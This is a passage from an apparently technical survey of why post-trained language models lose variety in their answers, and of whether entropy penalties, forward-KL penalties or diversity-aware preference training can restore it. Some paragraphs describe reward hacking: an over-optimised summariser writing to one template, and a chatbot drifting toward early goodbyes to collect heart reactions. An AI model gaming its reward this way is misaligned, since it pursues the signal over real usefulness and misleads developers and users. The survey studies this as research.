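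This exchange doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, though. OpenAI had said that it trained its deployed instruction-following models on the same feedback data as its RLHF models, by a "similar but slightly different" method. The replication also measured the probabilities of single tokens, which can stay spread out even if every story ends the same way. The post describes an OpenAI model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, whatever the prompt, after it was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Another OpenAI model, over-optimised against predicted human ratings, wrote all its summaries to one template, including typos such as "postponees". A reward clearly caused output collapse in these two cases, but the training went much further than a developer would normally take it for a product.

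Newer models still have trouble choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even spread over several options, and more than 94% of the answers named the same option. For some prompts, the log-odds in favour of the top option exceeded 14, or about 1.2 million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve that to 7, still about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to post-training, but that includes both SFT and preference training.

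### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 to separate the stages of post-training. The checkpoints all had 7 billion parameters and derived from one base model. They gave each checkpoint prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values, and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

The checkpoints belong to three lines. "Think" models reason at length before answering, and their SFT data was about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. "Instruct" models answer directly, and their SFT data was about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three versions of GPT. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

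The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened before preference training began, so the rival explanation is clearly better for this line. In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss, so preference training mattered more where SFT had left some variety to remove.

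The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than the base model. Diversity fell by 62 points in the Think SFT, then rose by 24 in the Instruct SFT. Further fine-tuning can therefore restore some variety, but retraining a collapsed model may have contributed to the rise, whatever the examples. The results don't show how the Instruct examples would have affected the base model directly, or whether broader examples would have protected the Think line.

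Preference training could also cause a loss of variety that appears during SFT. The models that wrote the SFT examples had already been through post-training. If preference training had narrowed their answers, Olmo would have picked up that narrowness by imitation, much as GPT-5.5 may have picked up goblins. Comparing Olmo's stages can't detect this, because the narrowing would have happened in another company's model.

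On average, reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety of the Think models' answers and slightly reduced that of the Instruct models' answers, although both lines used the same method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had so little variety left that it could only increase. The Instruct models lost much more on school maths problems, where this stage alone removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

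The RL-Zero models skipped SFT and kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they also learned less, which weakens the case for skipping SFT. They solved 50 to 61% of the school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The diversity they kept also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99%, while those rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%.

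The study's main limitation as a test of the hypothesis is that no stage learned from user ratings. GPT judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct. Reinforcement learning used no KL penalty and rewarded answers that a program could check, and checking whether a sum is correct doesn't reward a cheerful tone. The Olmo results therefore show that severe narrowing doesn't require user feedback, but not how much narrowing such feedback would add.

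### Losing mistakes and losing good answers

Across the 15 tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers out of 16, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The phrase-based score stayed level or rose, as it did on the story prompts described earlier.

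Some of the lost content was simply wrong. To separate this harmless loss from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, among all 16 answers and among the correct ones only. The share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is then

fall in distance among correct answers ÷ fall in distance among all answers

Suppose the distance between answers falls from 0.50 to 0.20 among all answers and from 0.30 to 0.18 among correct ones. The drops are 0.30 and 0.12, so 40% of the lost variety is narrowing among correct answers and the other 60% comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

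The real shares varied widely:

| Task | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| Maths | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP problems) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval problems) | under 10% |

The low figures for programming may understate the loss of variety, because embeddings made for ordinary text can miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs and found that those from the Think model were much more alike than those from the base model.

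Even narrowing that looks harmless can make majority voting less useful. This common way to improve accuracy samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. On school maths problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's 16 answers were nearly identical. On a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

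Stories have no correct answers, so the same split isn't possible. The base model's stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, and those of both final models scored about 2.6, a drop of 63%. Yet the final models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety and won about half the time, which makes sense because its training never rewarded good stories.

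The 97% is partly due to a weak baseline, since a base model hasn't learned to follow a writing request. The judge was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, that compared stories in pairs, so it couldn't penalise a plot for appearing sixteen times. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, which would favour conventional stories. The paper also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which writing it prefers as a judge. If so, the loss of variety can't be explained simply by the model learning to write what it already prefers.

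### Fiction that loses its drama

In a larger Olmo model, preference training plays a bigger role in the loss of variety. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, at four points each and had 32-billion-parameter checkpoints continue them. Each checkpoint wrote five continuations from every point, which the researchers compared with one another and with the human ending.

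Before post-training, the model's writing was more melodramatic than the human authors'. About 47% of the sentences in its *New Yorker* continuations expressed conflict, compared with 20% in the originals. After all the post-training stages, only 7.5% expressed conflict, and the share of emotionally neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% for the human authors. The stories also moved between topics in more even steps, whereas human authors tend to linger on one topic and then jump to another.

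The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. SFT cut this variation to 84% of the human level, and DPO cut it further, to about half the human level. Much of the variation SFT removed was above the human level, and DPO did more than SFT to push the model below it. Variation among five continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage, which again used checkable rewards, changed little.

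The DPO result is also easier to interpret than the SFT result, because the SFT step changed both the training and the prompt. The base model continued raw text, while the later checkpoints received an instruction in chat format. Li and colleagues do not claim a mechanism. The preference pairs may have rewarded conventional writing, or the SFT data may have contained too much businesslike prose.

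*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the reverse of what happened in the Think line. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B's base model gave about 9.3 distinct answers in ten attempts at a question, while the finished assistant gave 3.6, but it did not test the stages in between. It also grouped answers by shared phrases, so it measures differences in wording more than in meaning.

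In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), DPO and reinforcement learning didn't reduce the number of meaningfully different answers, and sometimes increased it. But the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so it may already have lost most of its variety. SFT doesn't always narrow answers either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more diverse than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it whether they start out too varied or not varied enough. The effect of a training stage seems to depend on how varied the model already was and how varied the new data is.

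### The chat format as a trigger

A model can also give more varied answers without any change to its weights. Chat systems wrap each message in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) ran five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks with and without the template. Removing it raised diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance between completions of the same short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

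Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or keeping just the plain words "user" and "assistant", helped only modestly. The models seem to have learned to give a particular kind of answer to anything laid out like a chat.

Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same examples in two formats, with and without a template. The version trained without a template gave more varied answers on eight of the nine tasks than the version that trained and answered with one. A reward model also scored the first version's answers higher. Since the examples were the same, their content can't explain the whole difference. The model also learns to imitate the format, and using one format everywhere may lead it to answer very different requests in the same way.

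In the same experiments, deleting the template from a finished model also cut accuracy on school maths from 39% to 24% and success at following checkable instructions from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra variety may come from answers that stray from the request.

These results complicate Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at answer time alone can't fix it. They tested this by making the Think models answer without reasoning first, which reduced accuracy but didn't restore diversity. That rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but not the chat format. Yun and colleagues' models kept some variety that the chat template was suppressing.

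### Raters who like what they know

Preference training might narrow answers because people prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They attribute it to well-established findings in cognitive psychology, report evidence for it in preference datasets and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. (The title refers to a prompting method they propose as a remedy.)

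The formula for the target of KL-penalised training shows how such a bias could work. Suppose raters score an answer by its usefulness, u, plus a small bonus for familiarity, and that familiar answers are the ones the reference model already finds probable:

r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( u(y)/β )

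When two answers are equally useful, the bias makes training raise their original ratio to a power greater than one instead of leaving it unchanged. If the cooking assistant starts with 60% omelettes and 40% salmon, and α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69/31. If β is 0.02, the power is 6 and the split becomes 92/8.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfect estimate of people's preferences will include their taste for conventional answers, and that collecting more ratings won't remove it. A model that learns this taste is reward hacking only if the developer wanted the more useful answer rather than the one people choose.

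### Elias and the lighthouse

Typicality can't fully explain the loss of variety, because some habits that models acquire are rare in ordinary text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Over half mentioned a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

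Olmo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Only 3.9% of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words. A model that matched this rate would use them in about 4% of its stories, not 88%. The share rose in the later stages, from 3.0% of the SFT stories to 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning.

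This seems to count against plain imitation, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about cartoons, games and Japanese media, presumably because users asked for it. A fairer test would measure how often the words appear in answers to equally bare requests, and that share could be much higher. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possibility, that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content and fall back on whatever is left, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

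They also counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. DPO directly trained the model to favour lighthouses only if the preferred stories mention them more often than the rejected ones do. Giving each Olmo checkpoint the same bare requests would also help show when the name Elias starts to appear.

### Similar answers from different companies

The lighthouse shared by four companies' models is an example of a broader pattern. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers from each. They measured similarity with embeddings, where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also shared phrases in their advertisements for the same phone case.

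Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is close to 0.1. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two companies' models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models share ideas. Some effect remained, because the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

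Models from different companies largely agreed on one prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, though. Neither team collected human answers, and many people might also compare time to a river.

This agreement is evidence against chance as the main cause. If each model had drifted at random towards one of several equally rewarded answers, as the route-finding model did, different companies' models should have ended up with different favourites. The models must share some influence, which could be similar training text, examples written by one another's models, or raters with similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open because the companies don't disclose enough about their training.

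With 25 people judging each example, reward models matched human ratings less well on answers people disagreed about. The models may learn what most people like but capture tastes that vary from person to person less faithfully, which would narrow answers further than the raters' own preferences require.

### Telling the explanations apart

Imitation of narrow examples is the best-supported explanation so far, because the Think line collapsed before any preference training. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on equally good examples, using two teacher models for one copy and twenty for the other. If narrow examples are responsible, the copy with twenty teachers should stay more varied. Training a third copy only on human-written examples could test whether the teachers had passed on the effects of their own preference training.

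Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar answers, is a plausible explanation for the loss of variety under DPO, but the Olmo studies didn't test it. Researchers could do so by rebuilding the preference pairs so that the chosen and rejected answers are equally familiar on average, then repeating the training. If typicality bias is the cause, the model should lose much less variety. Some of Olmo's pairs came from a model judge, so the test should cover bias in model judges as well as in people.

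If reward hacking caused the narrowing, the reward model's scores should keep rising while ratings from new people, or some better measure of usefulness, stall or fall. OpenAI's over-optimised summariser is the kind of model that would show this pattern. If the cause was rater bias, new raters should still prefer the narrowed answers, because the model has learned what raters like. None of the comparisons of Olmo's stages tracked both the reward model's scores and one of these other measures, so they neither show that hacking caused the narrowing nor rule it out.

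The experiment most relevant to user feedback would train three copies of one SFT checkpoint, one on annotators' choices, one on users' heart reactions and one on verifiable rewards. All three would use the same prompts and KL penalty. Anyone can download a suitable Olmo checkpoint, but an outside team would need a company to share its data on heart reactions.

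## Experiments with entropy penalties

An entropy penalty discourages narrow output, whether imitation, raters' tastes or a hacked reward caused it. Researchers have tested it mostly on models that solve maths problems. In the trial closest to ordinary chat, the penalty made answers more varied, but quality fell as the penalty grew.

### The term and its names

The penalty adds a third term to the training objective:

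average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) + α × H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and α sets its weight. A policy that always gives the same answer gets no reward from this term.

An "entropy bonus" is usually the same term as an entropy penalty, but entropy minimisation does the opposite, training a model to be more certain in the hope that its most confident answers are more often right. A paper that reports gains from "penalising entropy" could therefore be evidence against using high entropy as a remedy.

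Researchers also measure H in different ways. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over all positions in the answer. Whole-answer entropy instead measures how widely probability is spread over complete answers, and equals the sum of the token entropies in each answer, averaged over the answers the model writes.

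Neither whole-answer entropy nor per-token entropy measures variety of ideas. Suppose a cooking assistant suggests omelettes or salmon with equal probability in a 20-token reply, and all the other words are fixed. Its whole-answer entropy is 1 bit, or 0.05 bits per token. A second assistant always suggests omelettes, also in 20 tokens, but picks between two synonyms with equal probability at ten places, so it has 1,024 ways to word the same suggestion. Its whole-answer entropy is 10 bits, or 0.5 bits per token. Either penalty would favour the second assistant.

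A token-level penalty can also damage long answers, because it flattens the probability distribution for each token separately. If it moves 0.1% of the probability at every position onto nonsense tokens, 39% of 500-token answers will contain at least one such token.

### How the penalty lets in junk

The KL and entropy terms both contain log π, so the objective is the average, over answers the policy writes, of

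r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (α + β) log π(y)

The same steps that gave the target for the KL penalty alone now give

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( r(y)/(α+β) )

The entropy term divides reward gaps by a larger number, so they matter less. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below one, which makes them more even.

This evening-out can restore variety, which a KL penalty can't do. If both dishes earn the same reward and the reference model favours omelettes by 15 to 1, setting α equal to β makes the power one half and reduces the ratio to about 3.9 to 1 (√15). An entropy penalty could therefore partly reverse the narrowing caused by SFT.

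The entropy term makes bad answers more probable in the same way. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.399 and rewards of 1 and 0.9. A million junk strings share the remaining 0.001 equally and have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the formula takes the square root of each reference probability and divides each reward by 0.2. Before normalization, A has a weight of 0.775 × e⁵, or about 115, and B has 0.632 × e^4.5, or about 57. Each junk string has a weight of only 0.00003, but the million together have about 32, or 15.5% of the total.

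| Weights | A | B | All junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, α = 0 | 80% | 20% | near 0 |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.05 | 72% | 28% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 56.5% | 28% | 15.5% |
| β = 0.1, α = 0.2 | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| β = 0.2, α = 0 | 71% | 29% | near 0 |

At α = 0.05, B's share rises with almost no increase in bad strings. At α = 0.2, bad strings make up nearly all of the target. The safe range of α depends on how many bad strings exist and how improbable they were at the start, and both vary from prompt to prompt. Doubling β instead gives nearly the same split between A and B as α = 0.05, with hardly any bad strings, because a KL penalty leaves the reference probabilities as they are.

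*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) gives a similar explanation for why entropy bonuses work well in games and robotics but help language models little or not at all. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, and very few of them are good. Shen proposes computing the entropy over a smaller set of tokens. If the penalty in the example applied only to the choice between A and B, α = 0.1 would give a split of about 67/33 with almost no junk.

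If the developer updates the reference after each round of training, the omelette's lead grows without limit under a KL penalty alone. Adding the entropy term makes the log-odds settle at the reward gap divided by α. For a gap of 0.1 and α = 0.1, the split between omelettes and salmon levels off at 73/27. But each update also weakens the reference model's protection against junk. In the example with A and B, junk would reach 71% of the target after the second round and approach 97% after many. A developer who relies on an entropy term therefore has good reason to keep the original reference.

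### A trial on chat preferences

The trial closest to ordinary chat is in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They note that the KL penalty already contains an entropy term, and they gave that term its own weight in a variant of DPO called Soft Preference Learning (SPL). They describe the weight as a "global temperature", equal to (α + β)/β. A global temperature of 1 is ordinary DPO, and with their β of 0.1, a global temperature of 2 corresponds to α = 0.1.

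In theory, SPL can match the mix of people's preferences more closely than a strong KL penalty can. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer omelettes, but the reference model suggests them 80% of the time. With β = 1 and no entropy term, the target is 86% omelettes. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the target is 63%, because the reference model has little influence.

Slocum and colleagues found that an intermediate setting, rather than such a high one, worked best in practice. They suggest that noisy ratings may be partly responsible. In the preference dataset the researchers used, raters disagreed roughly 37% of the time. If much of that disagreement was random, favouring the majority filters out some of the noise.

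The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, at global temperatures from 1 to 11. Each version wrote 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. The main alternative was ordinary DPO with a higher sampling temperature. The researchers used three measures of quality and three of diversity. The diversity measures included embedding distance and a model judge's ratings of how far answers disagreed. SPL gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. When DPO also used sampling rules that discard improbable tokens, SPL beat all of them in six of the nine pairings.

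One request was for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. Both of the printed DPO stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. At a global temperature of 2, one story is about a Dr. Alanna and her mother, and another is about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister. A sampling temperature of 1.4 also changed the characters, but one of those stories broke down into fragments of code.

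SPL also widened the range of opinions. Slocum and colleagues asked for 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had a model judge rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. With SPL at a global temperature of 2, the ratings varied more than under ordinary DPO, and the text stayed more coherent than at a sampling temperature of 1.4.

Quality fell as the global temperature rose, but answers never became mostly nonsense, even at a temperature of 11. In the example with a million junk strings, that setting would make the target almost entirely junk. The difference may come from the training method. DPO and SPL compare pairs of existing answers, so training never rewards the model for producing random strings. The runs also lasted only 5,000 steps and probably stopped well short of the formula's target.

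In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained another version of Mistral on a general preference dataset and tested it on maths. The table shows how often at least one attempt at a school maths problem was correct:

| Difficulty | Attempts | DPO | SPL, temperature 1.1 | SPL, temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
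| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 58.3% | 43.1% |

A global temperature of 1.1 means an α of only 0.01, but it cut the single-attempt success rate on easy problems from 34% to 24%. SPL helped most when the model had many attempts at a hard problem. Even then, it helps a user only if something can pick out the correct answer from 128 attempts. The best temperature also depended on the problems. At 128 attempts, a temperature of 1.2 did worse than DPO on the hard school problems but better than both DPO and 1.1 on the hardest problems in a competition maths set.

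The results from Slocum and colleagues are fairly good evidence that an entropy penalty can increase semantic diversity in chat. They aren't evidence that the penalty prevents reward hacking, because the experiments used fixed preference datasets and didn't track a hack such as early goodbyes. The chat model had also already been through post-training, so the results don't show how much diversity the penalty would preserve if a developer used it throughout post-training.

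### Why one fixed weight fails in maths

Most other trials use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy falls sharply early in training unless the developer intervenes. According to a 2025 blog post on the paper, they trained 11 open models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual performance gain.

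Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to the relationship between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

If a is 0.5, b is 1 and entropy starts at 0.3, predicted accuracy starts at 33%. It rises to 46% once entropy has fallen by 73%, and reaches its maximum of 50% when entropy is zero.

The formula doesn't show that a penalty would help, because if a and b stayed the same, keeping entropy high would keep accuracy low. A penalty can raise the maximum accuracy only if the extra variety during training helps the model find solutions it would otherwise have missed, which would change a or b.

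Cui and colleagues also derived why entropy falls. A small update changes the entropy of the next-token probabilities by approximately

−Cov( log p, Δz )

where p is a token's probability and Δz is how much the update raises its score. The covariance is positive when the update mostly raises tokens that were already probable, and entropy then falls. Raising a rare token has the opposite effect. In their experiments the covariance was positive for most of training.

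A fixed entropy bonus is poorly suited to this pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain that a small coefficient doesn't prevent the collapse, while a large one can cause an "entropy explosion", in which training becomes unstable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. Raising the coefficient improved accuracy on competition problems up to a point, but lowered it on school problems. At 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and the answers became much longer.

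Initial entropy also varies. Zhang and colleagues measured values from 0.07 to 1.44 across two models, two datasets and two sampling temperatures. A coefficient carefully tuned for one developer's setup may therefore fail or do harm in another's.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of post-training, also reports that an entropy bonus on all tokens had no stable setting, because it raised entropy everywhere while only some tokens were causing the collapse.

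### Adjusting the penalty during training

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to adjust the entropy bonus's coefficient during training. They set a target of 40% of the model's initial entropy. Training raises the coefficient by a small step whenever entropy is below the target and lowers it whenever entropy is above. Harder questions get more of the bonus. The model attempts each question several times, and at the default setting the bonus applies only if fewer than 20% of the attempts succeed. A question with a 10% success rate gets half of the full coefficient.

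They compared the methods on four sets of maths problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training method | Average accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| No entropy bonus | 46.0% |
| Fixed bonus | 48.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 55.0% |
| Adaptive bonus | 55.4% |

The fixed bonus helped a little, and the adaptive one helped much more. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with the adaptive bonus solved 76.0% of problems, compared with 66.0% for the model trained without a bonus and 66.6% for the base model. Training without a bonus made the model more accurate but did not increase the share of problems it could solve, while the adaptive bonus improved both.

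Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method has no entropy bonus. It blocks updates on some of the tokens with the highest covariance, while their other method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to those tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, reports average scores on a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8% for ordinary training, 50.3% for Clip-Cov and 52.2% for KL-Cov. Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary training, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The gains on a 7-billion-parameter model were smaller, at about two points.

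Other methods also control entropy selectively. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies an entropy bonus only to probable tokens at the most uncertain positions, and keeps entropy near its initial level. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) varies the KL penalty by token, with the strongest penalty on tokens that have both low entropy and high covariance. *EntroPIC* steadies entropy by adjusting the weights of good and bad answers in training.

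A developer can also raise entropy without adding an entropy term to the training objective. Common training methods clip each update, which limits how far it can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on decreases raises entropy and the limit on increases lowers it, even when rewards are random. A model's entropy may therefore fall partly because of the clipping settings, regardless of which outputs are rewarded.

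The reported scores for these methods are on math problems, not conversation. Zhang and colleagues' method would need changes before it could work in chat, because a program can check whether a sum is correct but not whether a bedtime story succeeded. A developer could estimate difficulty with a reward model instead, but the estimate would then depend on the same scores that the model may be hacking. Solving more problems in 32 attempts is also only indirect evidence of variety, and it doesn't show that a model would give more varied answers when asked for dinner ideas.

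### Low entropy without lost accuracy

High entropy isn't necessary for good results in maths. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of maths problems. The best method solved 77% at the larger size, so GTPO was less accurate, but its accuracy hadn't collapsed. Methods that preserved more entropy weren't consistently more accurate, and the paper concludes that overall entropy is an ambiguous diagnostic rather than something to maximise.

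This result doesn't establish that lowering entropy caused any improvement. Zhang and colleagues' own tests of the target provide stronger evidence. Accuracy was highest when they let entropy fall to 40% of its initial level, and worse at 80% or more and at 30% or less. In this setting, a moderate drop in entropy improved accuracy, presumably because much of the lost variety was mistakes.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* also found that protecting entropy doesn't guarantee stable training. In the larger model, accuracy under Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered, although *What Broke & Why* had praised the method for holding entropy within a steady range. Answers reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, the model had few successes to learn from.

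### Penalties for dropping answers

Another approach uses forward KL, the reversed form of the KL penalty mentioned earlier. The standard penalty is an average over the answers the policy writes, so an answer it stops writing drops out of the average.

Suppose the reference model suggests omelettes 80% of the time and salmon 20%. The standard KL term is about 0.22 whether the policy cuts salmon to 0.1% or to one in a million. Forward KL weights salmon by its 20% probability in the reference model, so the term is 0.88 in the first case and 2.26 in the second, and it keeps growing as salmon's probability approaches zero. Researchers call such measures "mass-covering".

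In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a method called DPH-RL on this idea. It samples answers from the initial model and penalises the policy for becoming unlikely to produce them. They report higher accuracy in tests on maths and database queries, both on single attempts and over several, and less forgetting of other skills.

The forward version also handles junk better than an entropy bonus. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the target for this penalty is

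π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, the earlier example gives 77.5% for A, 22.5% for B and 0.01% for junk. The difference from the standard penalty is much larger when β is small. At β = 0.01, B keeps 3.8% under forward KL but only 0.003% under standard KL.

Neither figure represents much variety, though, so GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to reversed penalties still applies. DPH-RL at least prevents the loss of variety from compounding within a training run, because it keeps using the initial policy as a reference. It can't restore variety that the initial policy has already lost, whereas an entropy bonus can.

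Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, random drift from noise in the updates lowers expected entropy over repeated training, whether every answer earns +1 or every answer earns −1. They propose penalizing changes in how the model distributes probability among correct answers, which would leave it free to drop wrong ones. To use this penalty in chat, someone would first have to decide which answers count as correct.

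### Testing the penalty on "bye"

Meta AI's habit of saying "bye" was still rare as it spread, so the entropy of whether the word appeared tripled. A penalty for low entropy in that choice would therefore not have opposed the habit. Cui and colleagues' covariance formula implies the same thing, since a reward that makes a rare choice more common increases entropy.

The entropy penalty could even have made the model say goodbye more often. Suppose the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1 and, without an entropy penalty, the reward for hearts raises the target share of messages with a goodbye from 0.72% to 2.8%. Adding an entropy penalty with weight α = 0.1, applied only to whether "bye" appears, would raise the target to 14.5%. Doubling β instead would lower the target from 2.8% to 1.4%, because a KL penalty discourages any move away from the original rate.

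This calculation concerns one feature, not the whole distribution of answers. Total entropy also depends on how varied the messages are with and without a goodbye:

total entropy = entropy of whether "bye" appears + average entropy within the two groups

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) uses a similar split to study how training changes the entropy of next-token probabilities. If goodbyes are much more alike than other messages, total entropy can fall even as the first part rises. For Meta AI, the first part rose by 0.12 bits while an extra 2.08% of messages contained a goodbye. Total entropy would have fallen only if messages with a goodbye had at least 5.9 bits less entropy than the others, roughly equivalent to having one-sixtieth as many ways to write them. That is possible for stock farewells, but Han and colleagues didn't measure it.

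An entropy penalty would have worked against the mental health chatbot's collapse into repeating "later", because that one word had displaced thousands of others. It would probably do little to stop a model from mentioning a goblin in one answer out of five, although many users would have noticed by then.

None of the entropy trials above trained on feedback from live users, so they don't show how the penalty would affect a model that learns from hearts or thumbs. Meta could find out by repeating its heart experiment with the "aggressive" weight on hearts and adding versions with different values of α and one with a larger β. If early goodbyes became less common without a loss of helpfulness, the entropy penalty would remedy reward hacking. If the goodbyes continued but answers became more varied in meaning, it would remedy only output collapse.

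## Experiments with training that rewards varied answers

An entropy penalty doesn't distinguish between a new answer, such as a different dish, and a rewording of the same answer. Several research groups have instead compared each answer with other answers to the same prompt during training. They use the comparison to choose training pairs, to calculate the reward, or to define the target distribution. One group changed the training data instead.

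### Choosing pairs that favour rare good answers

DPO learns from pairs of answers, so a developer can encourage variety by changing how the pairs are chosen. Developers usually sample several answers, score them with a reward model and train the chat model to prefer the best to the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which instead picks the rarest of the good answers and rejects the most common of the bad ones.

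A setting called ρ decides which answers count as good or bad. At 30%, good answers are those with scores in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest, and bad answers are those in the bottom 30%. Suppose the cooking assistant gives four answers to "What should I cook tonight?":

| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model | Status at ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herb omelette | 1.0 | 40% | Good |
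| Baked salmon | 0.8 | 5% | Good |
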